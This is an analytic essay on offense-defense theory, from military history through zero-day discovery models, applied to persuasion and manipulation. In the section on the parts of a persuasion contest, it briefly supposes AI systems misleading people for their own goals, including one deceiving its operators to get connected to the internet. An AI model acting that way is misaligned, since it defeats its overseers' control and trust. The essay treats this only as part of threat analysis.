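# The Offense-Defense Balance in Persuasion and How It Changes with Investment

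## What the offense-defense balance is, and what it means for persuasion

In security studies, the study of war and military power, the offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Offense-defense theory is a family of hypotheses about what happens when that balance shifts, mainly that war becomes more likely when offense has the advantage. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) describes how scholars have used the theory to explain the outbreak of the First World War, arms races and how states choose allies. Writers on computer security later borrowed the concept. It also applies to persuasion, where an attacker tries to change someone's beliefs or choices and the target is human judgment.

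### Taking territory and holding it

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its classic form in 1978, in his work on the security dilemma. The dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbors less safe. The neighbors arm in reply, and states that all prefer peace can end up in an arms race or a war. Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended mostly on two variables. The first is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

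If defense has the advantage, a state that buys more arms adds more to its own security than it takes from its neighbor's, and the neighbor can make up the loss with a smaller purchase. Each purchase is smaller than the last, so the buildup levels off. If a dollar spent on offense can overcome a dollar spent on defense, both sides have reason to build forces for attack, and even a state that only wants to keep what it has may find that it can only be safe by expanding.

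The second variable matters because a state that can arm visibly for defense alone need not frighten anyone. Fortresses and fixed guns are almost purely defensive, since they cannot occupy foreign land. Most weapons are harder to classify. For example, tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, and a well-placed French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) also attributes a strategic objection to offensive realism, which is that a state can hardly prove peaceful intent by its choice of weapons if aggressors have every reason to hide their intent.

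Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten effects of easy conquest that make war more likely. States are more tempted to attack, because attacks succeed more often and with lighter losses. They are also more afraid, because their borders are hard to defend, so they seek wider borders and resist every gain by a rival. Striking first brings a larger advantage, secrecy grows, negotiations fail more often, and states adopt more offensive doctrines, which make conquest easier still. Van Evera adds that the mere belief in an offensive advantage has the same effects, and judges from his case studies that this belief has mattered more than the reality. Europe before 1914 is the standard example. Bismarck's wars had been short, with light losses for the winner. Statesmen armed and made alliances in the expectation that the next war would be similar, but it became a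 stalemate.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 for a rival prediction, that states might become more careful when conquest is easy because the loser may lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in the historical record who reasoned that way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* formally models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As offense grows stronger, their welfare first falls and then rises. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter attack. They do worst in the middle of the range, where they arm heavily and wars are large. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. So even in the study of war, where the idea originated, a greater offensive advantage does not always make states worse off.

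### How to measure a balance

Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces for attack. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, turned this into a ratio of the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a high value means that defense is easy.

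*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) repeats a military rule of thumb that an invading force should be three times the size of the defending one. If soldiers on both sides cost the same, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is 3. Against 100,000 defenders, the attacker needs 300,000 troops. If a new weapon cuts this to 150,000, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the balance has moved toward offense, although the attacker still has to outspend the defender. Van Evera uses "offense dominant" in this relative sense. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he uses the term to mean only that conquest is easier than usual.

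Van Evera offers two measures. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. The second is the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Both describe how the attacker's chance of success, *P*(*A*, *D*), depends on what the attacker invests, *A*, and what the defender invests, *D*. The first measure is the value of *P* when *A* equals *D*. The second is the ratio *A*/*D* at which *P* equals a chosen value, such as one half. Glaser and Kaufmann calculate something close to this second measure.

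Jervis separated the question of cost from the question of who gains by moving first: with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike or to wait to be attacked? Offense can have the advantage in cost even when striking first gains nothing. Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack at any price, yet two states whose missiles sit in hardened silos have no reason to shoot first, since the victim could still destroy the attacker. Unprotected bombers on an airfield do give their owner a reason to strike first, because it may lose them by waiting. Cost mostly affects arms races, while the advantage of moving first affects how dangerous a crisis is. The two are connected because a first strike can achieve more when conquest is easier. In Van Evera's example, a surprise strike turns the attacker's force ratio from 1 to 2 into 2 to 1. This achieves little if conquest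 takes 3 to 1, but it decides the war if conquest takes 1.5 to 1.

### From armies to computer networks, and a doubt about the concept

The common belief in cybersecurity is that offense has the advantage, while the usual view of land war is that defense does. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. Two of them seem to contradict each other, that attackers need only one success and that attackers must penetrate all defenses. They can both be true because a network has many possible entrances, and there may be several barriers in a row behind any one of them. Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single verdict on whether AI will help offense or defense. He also notes, citing Rebecca Slayton's 2017 work among others, that there is no consensus on which of the two cyber conflict has favored so far.

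Objections to the concept itself are older. Van Evera counts technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy among the things that set the balance. According to Lynn-Jones, critics including Richard Betts and Keir Lieber replied that this definition is so broad that the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy becomes nearly true by definition. Critics of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio said that it confuses the balance with power and skill, and neglects how two forces interact in battle. Lynn-Jones also reports that Stephen Biddle, Lieber and Fearon tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and concluded that it fails.

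The point about skill applies most widely. If a good army can hold a line that a bad army with the same equipment would lose, then a ratio measured on one pair of opponents may be wrong for another. The problem is extreme in cyber conflict, where Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

Lynn-Jones accepts that there are several offense-defense balances rather than one, at the level of the world, a region or two particular states. Lohn takes much the same view of computer networks, where "balance" may refer to money spent, damage done, coercive leverage or inconvenience. On this approach, a claim about the balance is incomplete until it names an objective and a pair of actors. Many local balances explain less than a single one would, but claims about them can be checked. Claims about persuasion need to be just as specific, because persuaders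 and their goals differ at least as much as armies do.

### The parts of a persuasion contest

The attacker in persuasion is whoever tries to mislead, such as a fraudster, an advertiser, a political campaign, a foreign propaganda office, or possibly an AI system. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) considers both people who use AI systems to mislead others and future systems that might mislead people in pursuit of their own goals.

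The defender is harder to pin down. In war the state under attack usually does most of its own defending. In cybersecurity, as Lohn points out, target and defender are often different parties, since a firm may buy its antivirus software from one company and its protection against flooding attacks from another. Persuasion is closer to the cyber case. At least four parties can stand between a manipulator and a changed mind:

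| Defender | What it does | What it invests |
|---|---|---|
| The target | weighs the message, checks it, ignores it or refuses | attention, time, and honest messages wrongly turned away |
| An assistant, human or software | flags misleading statements and supplies missing context | expertise or training, running costs |
| A platform | labels, demotes or removes messages and accounts | moderators, detection tools, lost traffic |
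| A rival speaker | argues the other side before the same audience | research, skill, airtime |

An attacker may get past one of them and be stopped by another. A message that no platform would catch may fail against a well-informed listener, and a lonely target with poor judgment may be safe because a bank clerk asks questions about the transfer. So a target who would be easy to manipulate on their own may be hard to manipulate with these defenders in place.

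Investment includes money, capability (the skill and knowledge a side brings to the contest), and lost utility (what a side gives up to attack or defend). Lohn's example of lost utility is having to remember thirty passwords for the sake of security. In persuasion, lost utility can be the largest part of the investment. Someone who hangs up on every unknown caller is well protected against telephone fraud but will also miss legitimate calls, such as one from a hospital.

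Success needs the most careful definition, because an army either takes a town or doesn't, while beliefs shift by degrees and sometimes shift back. What counts as success depends on the attacker's objective. Tarsney observes that most scams deceive only a tiny fraction of the people they reach. That fraction can be enough to support a fraudster, but it is too small for a campaign that has to win an election. At the other extreme, an AI system trying to get its operators to connect it to the internet might need to deceive successfully only once or twice. The balance in persuasion can therefore favor offense for one objective and defense for another at the same time, even when both sides have the same technology.

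The military analogy misleads in one respect. A state defending its territory wants to keep its border where it is, but a person defending her judgment does not want to keep every belief she has, because some are wrong and she would be better off if an honest speaker changed them. Blocking all persuasion would therefore harm her too. Her defense has to stop manipulation while letting honest persuasion through, which requires a way to tell the two apart.

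### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Tarsney draws the line by asking what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Someone is in these conditions, with respect to a question or choice, if she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question or choice is. She may still draw the wrong conclusion, and Tarsney does not assume that she deliberates rationally. He keeps the standard this low so that researchers could put real people into something like these conditions and find out what they think.

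Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Tarsney groups both under "misleading". The word "manipulation", used broadly, can also cover both.

For a yes-or-no question, a message misleads the listener if it leaves her probability for a claim further from the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions than it was before. If she now gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and would endorse 0.6 under those conditions, a speaker who brings her to 0.5 has persuaded her without misleading her. A speaker who brings her to 0.95 has moved her in the right direction but still misled her, because she is now 0.35 away from 0.6 and was 0.3 away before. For choices, Tarsney uses a ranking. A message is manipulative if it tends to make her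 pick a different option from the one she would have picked without it, and if, from the semi-ideal standpoint, she would rank the new option below the original one for someone in her actual situation.

Two features of the definition suit a theory of attack and defense. It does not require a literal falsehood, so it covers a politician who says that "some people" may pay more tax when the plan raises everyone's. It also does not depend on the speaker's mental state, which matters when the speaker is a language model whose intentions people disagree about. Tarsney also drops the secrecy requirement in some other definitions, arguing that an advertisement can manipulate people who know it is an advertisement.

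A drawback of this definition is that it depends only on results. Suppose a speaker frightens someone into a choice she would have endorsed on reflection. Many people would call that manipulation, but it doesn't count as manipulation under the semi-ideal test. Definitions based on whether the speaker bypassed the listener's rational deliberation would cover this case, but they could also wrongly include a trustworthy adviser whom people sensibly believe without much thought. Results seem the better measure for a contest over the quality of human judgment, though the standard for judging them comes from the public record, so a badly distorted record would distort the standard too.

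Manipulation is hard to measure in practice. A full test compares what people believe before and after the message with what they endorse after long and informed reflection, across many people and many questions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single AI model. An experiment that measures only how far a message moved people's beliefs measures persuasion, but may not show whether any of it was manipulation.

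### The question of scale

These parts let us describe a persuasion contest much as Glaser and Kaufmann describe a war. If a fraudster spends $1,000 on approaching a wealthy target, her bank spends $1,000 on protecting her, and such attempts work one time in ten, those figures describe the balance between the fraudster and the bank when the objective is to defraud her.

But that is the balance at only one level of investment. If each side spends $100,000 instead, the ratio of investments is still one to one, but the definitions don't determine the new success rate. The fraudster might spend the extra money researching the target until he finds an approach that nobody had thought to guard against. The bank might spend its extra money guarding against that approach too. Or the extra spending might make little difference on either side, because the target was never going to be moved further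 than she already was. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pose the general question in their title, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* For persuasion, the question is whether *P*(*A*, *D*), the manipulator's chance of success, rises, falls, or does first one and then the other when attacker and defender both invest ten or a hundred times more.

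## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in ground invasions, and in cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, and trace it to four conditions that both kinds of attack meet. The conditions aren't specific to soldiers or software, so they can also be used to test whether persuasion follows the same pattern.

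### From a single ratio to a function

Economists who study competition and conflict use contest success functions, which relate what each side invests to how the contest turns out. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's version the function gives the attacker's expected success:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* and *D* are the two sides' investments, as before, and *S* measures how well the attack succeeds. If an attack can only succeed or fail, *F* is the probability *P*(*A*, *D*). Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow degrees of success. In an invasion, *S* could be the area captured, its economic value, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat.

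They then define two metrics of the balance. Ratio-for-success is Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio turned upside down and extended to any chosen level of success *s*. It divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that reaches *s*:

*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*}

A larger value means an easier attack. If the attacker needs $4 million to succeed against a defender who spends $1 million, the value is 0.25. If $2 million is enough, it is 0.5.

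For success-from-a-ratio, one chooses *r*, the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, and finds how well the attacker does:

*F*ᵣ(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

When *r* is 1 and success is all or nothing, this is Van Evera's chance of conquering a target with comparable resources.

Both metrics depend on *D*, and older definitions of the balance left this out. Lynn-Jones wrote in 1995 that if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that invests $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This works only if the same ratio holds at every level of spending, so that $6 million is just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided the assumption, though without drawing attention to it, because their ratio refers to the forces that a particular defender has deployed. But their definition still treats victory as all or nothing, and as certain once the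 attacker has spent enough.

The ratio can change as both sides invest more. If a state can afford to wall off only half its border, the wall does little good, because an attacker can go around it. With twice the money, the state can wall off the whole border, and the attacker has to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed through Belgium in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France did not extend them, so the defense might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

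A metric shows offensive scaling if it rises as *D* grows, and defensive scaling if it falls. It shows OD-scaling if it rises when investment is low enough and falls when investment is high enough. The two metrics usually move in similar ways.

### Ten points on a front

The idea behind the invasion model goes back at least to 1960, when Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer, argued that a defender needs a certain ratio of troops to space. With fewer troops, the line has gaps or weak points where an attacker can concentrate and break through. John Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate how large a force NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a model with several dozen parameters, in which extra troops help the attacker take territory when force levels are low and hinder the attacker when force levels are high. Garfinkel and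 Dafoe wanted a model simple enough to show why the effect reverses.

Their front has *N* points where an attack could come. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than *B* times as many troops there as the defender has. Neither side can usefully place more than *M* troops at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make a better target for artillery. The model also has four simplifications:

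- The attacker must destroy all the defenders at a point to get through, and each side's losses are proportional to the size of the force it faces.
- All points are alike.
- No reinforcements arrive.
- The defender cannot foresee where the attack will come, and both sides distribute their troops as well as they can.

The best plan for the defender is then to spread its troops evenly, and the best plan for the attacker is to fill as many points as possible to the maximum. Neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. The expected size of the force that breaks through is

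E[*S*] = Σ max{0, *a*ᵢ − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*)}, summed over the points *i* = 1 to *N*,

where *a*ᵢ = max{0, min(*M*, *A* − *M*(*i* − 1))} is the attacking force at point *i*. With 10 points, a 2:1 ratio for breakthrough and a maximum of one unit at each point, equal forces produce these results:

| Force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Force through at each attacked point | Total force through |
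|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit of defenders. It loses twice that amount, 0.2, and the other 0.8 gets through. As both sides add troops, the attacker can strike at more points, but each point also has more defenders. At first the extra points matter more. By the last row the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit because of the 2:1 advantage.

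Ratio-for-success also rises and then falls. The attacker needs 1.4 units to get one unit through against a defending force of 1, so the ratio is about 0.7. Against a force of 2 it needs 1.8, and the ratio is about 1.1. Against 4 it needs 5, and against 4.5 it needs 10, which brings the ratio down to 0.45. Ten units fill every point on the front, so the attacker cannot get a full unit through against a defending force larger than 4.5.

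The result depends on how one measures success. The table shows the total force that breaks through. As a share of the attacking force, the same figures are 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent, which is defensive scaling from the start. In the early phase, an attacker gains more in total as both sides grow, but less for each unit invested. Anyone who claims that attackers benefit from scale should therefore specify whether they mean the total gain or the gain per unit.

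Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced Germany to spread its troops among many plausible sites. The Allies had a large local advantage in numbers, but they still found the landings difficult and suffered heavy casualties. They were probably close to the maximum useful concentration of troops, since congestion was already a problem on Sword Beach. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have defended every plausible site comfortably. The Allies could have landed too few troops to achieve anything if both forces had been much smaller.

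### Ten flaws in a program

A zero day is a vulnerability that the software's developers and users don't know about. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four zero days in Windows. In the second model, the attacker is any party looking for zero days in a system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in patching that system, taken together. The attacker gains a zero day when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed.

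Each unit of effort is worth one expected discovery until there are no flaws left to find. The program has *N* flaws, nobody adds new ones during the contest, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker then finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the defender has missed any one of them with probability (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*. Multiplying the two gives

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

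With 10 flaws and equal efforts, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | more than 99% |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When both sides have invested little, they search in different places, and the defender misses most of the flaws the attacker finds. As both invest more, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found rises until each side has found half of all the flaws. After that it falls, because the defender finds more of the same flaws.

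The last column assumes that each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws, and it looks quite different from the column beside it. An attacker who needs only one way in still has a 90 percent chance of getting it when the defender has found nine flaws out of ten. For this objective the defender gets almost nothing from its investment until it has found nearly everything. The security researcher Ross Anderson had argued along similar lines that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favors the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all, as Rescorla recounts in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

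The more flaws there are, the more both sides must invest before the attacker's advantage starts to shrink. With 1,000 flaws instead of 10, equal efforts of 10 leave the attacker with 9.9 zero days, and an extra unit of defense removes only 0.01 of a zero day. The number of zero days keeps rising until each side's effort reaches 500. Someone who saw only the early part of this contest could reasonably conclude that defense was not worth funding.

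### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat both models as cases of a more general one. An attack surface consists of attack vectors, which are points on the front in one model and flaws in the program in the other. Each side's investment gives it some coverage of each vector, up to a maximum. At a point on the front, coverage is the number of troops there. For a flaw, it is 1 if the side has found it and 0 otherwise. A local contest success function gives the attacker's success at each vector. At a point on the front, this is *A*ᵢ − *B* × *D*ᵢ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a flaw, it is 1 if only the attacker has found it and 0 otherwise. A final function combines the local results into an overall result, which in both models is their sum.

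Four conditions are together enough for OD-scaling:

- **Local defense superiority:** an attack achieves approximately nothing at a vector that the defender has fully covered.
- **Defensive saturation:** above some level of investment, the defender has fully covered every vector.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve a non-negligible success at one or more vectors, because it covers them much better than the defender does.
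- **Aggregative success:** overall success is approximately zero if every local success is, and non-negligible if at least one local success is.

As both investments grow from zero at a fixed ratio, the attacker's success must rise and later fall. With no investment there is no attack, so success is zero. At some higher level, gap exploitation gives the attacker real success at one or more vectors, which by aggregative success means real success overall. Once the defender has saturated the surface, the attack fails at every vector by local defense superiority, and therefore fails as a whole by aggregative success. The argument doesn't guarantee a smooth curve with one peak. In the invasion model, when both sides have forces of 2.5, the attacker gets only 1.0 through, less than when both have 2 or 3, because the attacker's spare half unit achieves nothing.

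Changing the models one assumption at a time shows what each condition contributes. If an attacker needs only half as many troops as the defender at a point, *B* is 0.5 and local defense superiority no longer holds. With 10 units each, both sides have filled the front, but 5 units still break through, and adding troops on either side makes no difference. If both sides always find software flaws in the same order, equal effort never leaves the attacker anything to exploit. Aggregation can also fail. An invader who needs to get at least 2 units through never succeeds at equal forces, because at most 1.2 get through.

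The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the absence of one doesn't by itself show that attackers keep gaining. Suppose each unit of defense stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the number of attacks grows in proportion to the attacker's investment. Expected success is then *A* × (1/2)^*D*, where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. No amount of defense stops every attack, so the defender never reaches saturation. But at equal investments of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the attacker's expected success is 0.5, 0.5, 0.38, 0.16 and 0.01. Defense wins in the end because each new unit of defense works against every attack.

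Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling a useful baseline assumption across a range of cases, but two models are a small basis for a general rule. They judge that missile defense probably favors offense at every scale, while defense against drone swarms might show OD-scaling. Their conditions are more useful for checking individual cases than for predicting that defense will catch up everywhere.

### One round and a fixed surface

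Both models have a single round in which each side applies all its investment at once, so they cannot represent reinforcements, a second wave of attackers, or a defender who learns from the first attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that models with several rounds would usually scale in the same way, but they present this as a hypothesis they have not explored in depth. This is a substantial gap for contests in which both sides keep adapting to each other.

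The pattern depends even more on the attack surface staying fixed. In the software model, nobody writes new code during the search. If the number of flaws grows as fast as the two sides' efforts, the pattern disappears. Equal efforts of 5 on 10 flaws leave the attacker with 2.5 zero days, efforts of 10 on 20 flaws leave 5, and efforts of 20 on 40 flaws leave 10. Each doubling of investment doubles the attacker's success, and the defender never finds more than half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore attach a condition to their optimistic forecast for software: better search tools would decisively favor defense if they let defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

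The model also makes the simplifying assumption that flaws get no harder to find until none are left. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, reasonable adjustments for diminishing returns leave the basic mechanism in place. In a version where each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random, which may be one that the same side already knows, the attacker's success still rises and then falls. But when each side puts in 10 units of effort, about 2.3 zero days remain instead of none, and at 30 units each, about 0.4 remain. The defender still wins eventually, but only after both sides have put in several times as much effort.

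### Do defenders find what attackers find?

The assumption that the two sides discover flaws independently has the most evidence for and against it. The defender benefits from overlap because a flaw is worthless to the attacker once the defender finds it too. If there are 10 flaws and each side finds 5, independent searches overlap on an average of 2.5 flaws, which leaves 2.5 for the attacker. If both sides find the same 5, the attacker has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe report from their robustness analysis that more correlation between discoveries favors the defender. But an attacker who knows where the defender has looked, and searches elsewhere, could keep all 5.

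Eric Rescorla, a computer security engineer, argued that attackers and defenders find very few of the same flaws. He assumed that each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then at most the number of flaws people find during the software's life divided by the number it contains. If the software contains far more flaws than people find, this chance is close to zero, and a defender who fixes a flaw has probably fixed one that no attacker would have found.

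Rescorla used a May 2003 public index of vulnerabilities to estimate the size of the pool. If defenders were depleting the pool, discoveries in a program should become rarer as the program ages. He found no significant decline in discoveries for four widely used operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Under assumptions that deliberately exaggerated depletion, the pool had a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

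Rescorla added that publishing a flaw has a cost, because it tells every attacker about it while many machines remain unpatched for months. Let *C*pub be the damage after publication, *C*priv the extra damage if an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret, and *p* the chance of rediscovery. Publishing then reduces expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If secret exploitation would increase the damage by half, *p* must be above two thirds. This inequality leaves out timing. Even if attackers would eventually rediscover every flaw, society may prefer to suffer the damage later.

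The first part of this argument fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defense achieves little when effort is small compared with the number of flaws. The disagreement is over what happens when effort grows. The second part is harder to reconcile with the model, where a flaw closes as soon as the defender finds it. If finding and fixing a flaw also informs attackers, who can then use it against people who are slow to patch, local defense superiority is only partly true. Rescorla himself thought the data were in bad shape, could not control for changes in how hard people were searching, and did not claim to have shown that looking for flaws is a bad idea.

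Rescorla (2004) defended the assumption of random discovery on a cryptography mailing list. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that people experienced in a field tend to think alike, and so find the same bugs. Rescorla asked in reply how obvious errors could then survive for so long in popular programs (quoted in Simon, 2004). Both may be partly right. Rescorla's paper suggests that some flaws are so obvious that several people find them, while a large number of others are hardly ever found.

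Later measurements of overlap vary, but most are low. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits. Others had found about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities after a year, according to the passage CyberScoop quotes, and 40 percent after 14 years. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that this counts only discoveries that became public, while critics worry about rival states and criminals who keep theirs secret (The Intercept, 2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the public measure might also overestimate the risk. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap, with 12.7 percent across their data and a range from 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 percent for the Android operating system.

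*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that the pool of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD was being depleted. A larger data set has since shown that the depletion started later and went more slowly than Ozment first estimated.

In the model with independent discoveries, the overlap rate is the share of the surface that the defender has covered. Annual rates of 6 percent and aggregate rates of 13 or 22 percent are well below one half, on the part of the curve where more investment by both sides helps the attacker. This reading is rough because the studies measured different things over different periods. If experts tend to find the same flaws, the overlap rate overstates the defender's coverage, and the turning point is even further away. All of these data end in 2017 or earlier, so they can't show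 where the contest stands now. They do show that a contest can remain in its offensive phase for many years, even if the defensive phase would eventually come.

### Three ways technology moves a balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways a new technology can change an offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict with its own balance, as computer networks did. It can change the contest success function of an existing conflict, so that the same investments produce a different result. Machine guns and barbed wire did this before the First World War by making an army of a given size harder to defeat from the front. Or it can increase how much both sides invest without changing the function, which moves the contest to a different point on the same curve.

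The third way had received less attention, and they expect it to become more important as conflict becomes more automated. Running another copy of a program costs little, and computing has tended to get cheaper, so a side that relies on software can multiply its effort in a way that an army cannot. If we measure investment by capability, better tools also count as more investment. An attacker who can search ten times as much code for the same money has moved along the curve.

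A single technology can work in several of these ways at once, which makes its effect hard to predict. Automated tools for finding software flaws increase the effort on both sides, which favors the attacker when effort is low. If everyone uses similar tools, the two sides might also find more of the same flaws, which would favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect is ambiguous. For the same reason, a rise in successful attacks after a new technology arrives doesn't show whether the function has changed or both sides have only increased their effort.

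### The conditions as questions about persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe list cyberattacks based on social engineering, such as phishing, among the cases that future work might consider. In these attacks, the attacker tricks people instead of breaking software. Their conditions give four questions to ask about such attacks and about manipulation in general.

Local defense superiority requires that a manipulative technique fail against someone fully prepared for it. The technique must stop working on a person who knows it well and has help spotting it, and she must be able to reject it without also rejecting honest speakers who sound similar.

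Defensive saturation would require the number of openings for manipulation to be limited, or at least to grow more slowly than the effort to close them. Could a person and those who protect her ever cover them all without spending more money and attention, or losing more trust, than they could bear?

Whether a manipulator can find approaches that the defenders have not prepared for depends on what each side knows. It also matters whether the manipulator keeps finding new ones with further investment.

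Aggregative success concerns whether one deceived person, or one false belief, is enough to achieve the manipulator's objective, or whether the manipulator needs many successes at the same time.

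## Where defense has caught up with attack and where it has not

In missile defense, software security, spam filtering and protection against disease, both sides can invest more, but more investment affects the balance between them differently in each field. Much depends on whether a unit of defense stops one attack or many, and on how easily the attacker can produce a new kind of attack.

### Missiles and drone swarms

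Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies entirely on surface-to-air missiles for its defense. The attacker launches *A* missiles, and the ship launches *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its intended missile and no chance of hitting another one. A missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits, in a formula they adapt from a 2009 book by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, is

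E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If *P* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Attacking missiles | Interceptors | Interceptors per missile | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 250 | 750 | 3 | 1 |

With one interceptor per missile, a fifth of the missiles survive and half of those hit the ship. One missile in ten therefore hits at any scale, so 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce ten times as many hits as 10 against 10. Ratio-for-success also rises. To expect one hit, the attacker needs 10 missiles against 10 interceptors, 50 against 100, and 250 against 750.

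Each of the attacker's missiles is still as likely to hit, so growth increases only the total number of hits. For a warship, the total is what matters. If one hit is enough to disable the ship, the chance of disabling it is 65 percent with 10 missiles a side and more than 99.9 percent with 100.

Defense falls behind in this model because an interceptor can stop only one missile. If the attacker launches twice as many missiles, the ship needs twice as many interceptors to destroy the same fraction of them. Defense can win without saturation if each unit of defense works against every attack.

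The formula would also no longer apply if the ship could saturate its defense, surrounding itself with so many interceptors that every incoming missile would hit one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. A single ship can also store and launch only a limited number. The other conditions for OD-scaling hold. An intercepted missile does no damage, some missiles get through because interceptors miss, and each hit adds to the damage.

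In a fight between drone swarms, defensive drones also try to destroy attacking drones before they reach a target. But drones in a swarm can coordinate their movements closely, hover in one region and attack several opponents in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the air around a target without its drones colliding. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible here but far from certain. The case was speculative when they wrote in 2019, and it assumes that other drones are the main defense. If guns or weapons that clear a whole area matter more, a model of drones fighting drones is little help in predicting the outcome.

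### How long a search for flaws keeps finding them

In software, the question is whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws in a program. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe how discoveries slow down as a search goes on. They use a power law:

*R* = *C* × *t*^(−*α*)

*R* is the number of discoveries per week after *t* weeks, and *C* sets the initial rate. The exponent *α* measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. Adding up the discoveries between times *T*₁ and *T*₂ gives

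*S* = *C* / (1 − *α*) × (*T*₂^(1−*α*) − *T*₁^(1−*α*))

If *α* is above 1, this total approaches a limit, however long the search continues. If *α* is below 1, the total keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

For people who report flaws to a company for payment, Lohn and Jackson estimate an exponent of about 0.4 and a *C* of about 6. The total found after *T* weeks is then 10 × *T*^0.6, which is 10 flaws in the first week, 107 in the first year and 426 in ten years. After ten years, people are still finding about one flaw every two weeks.

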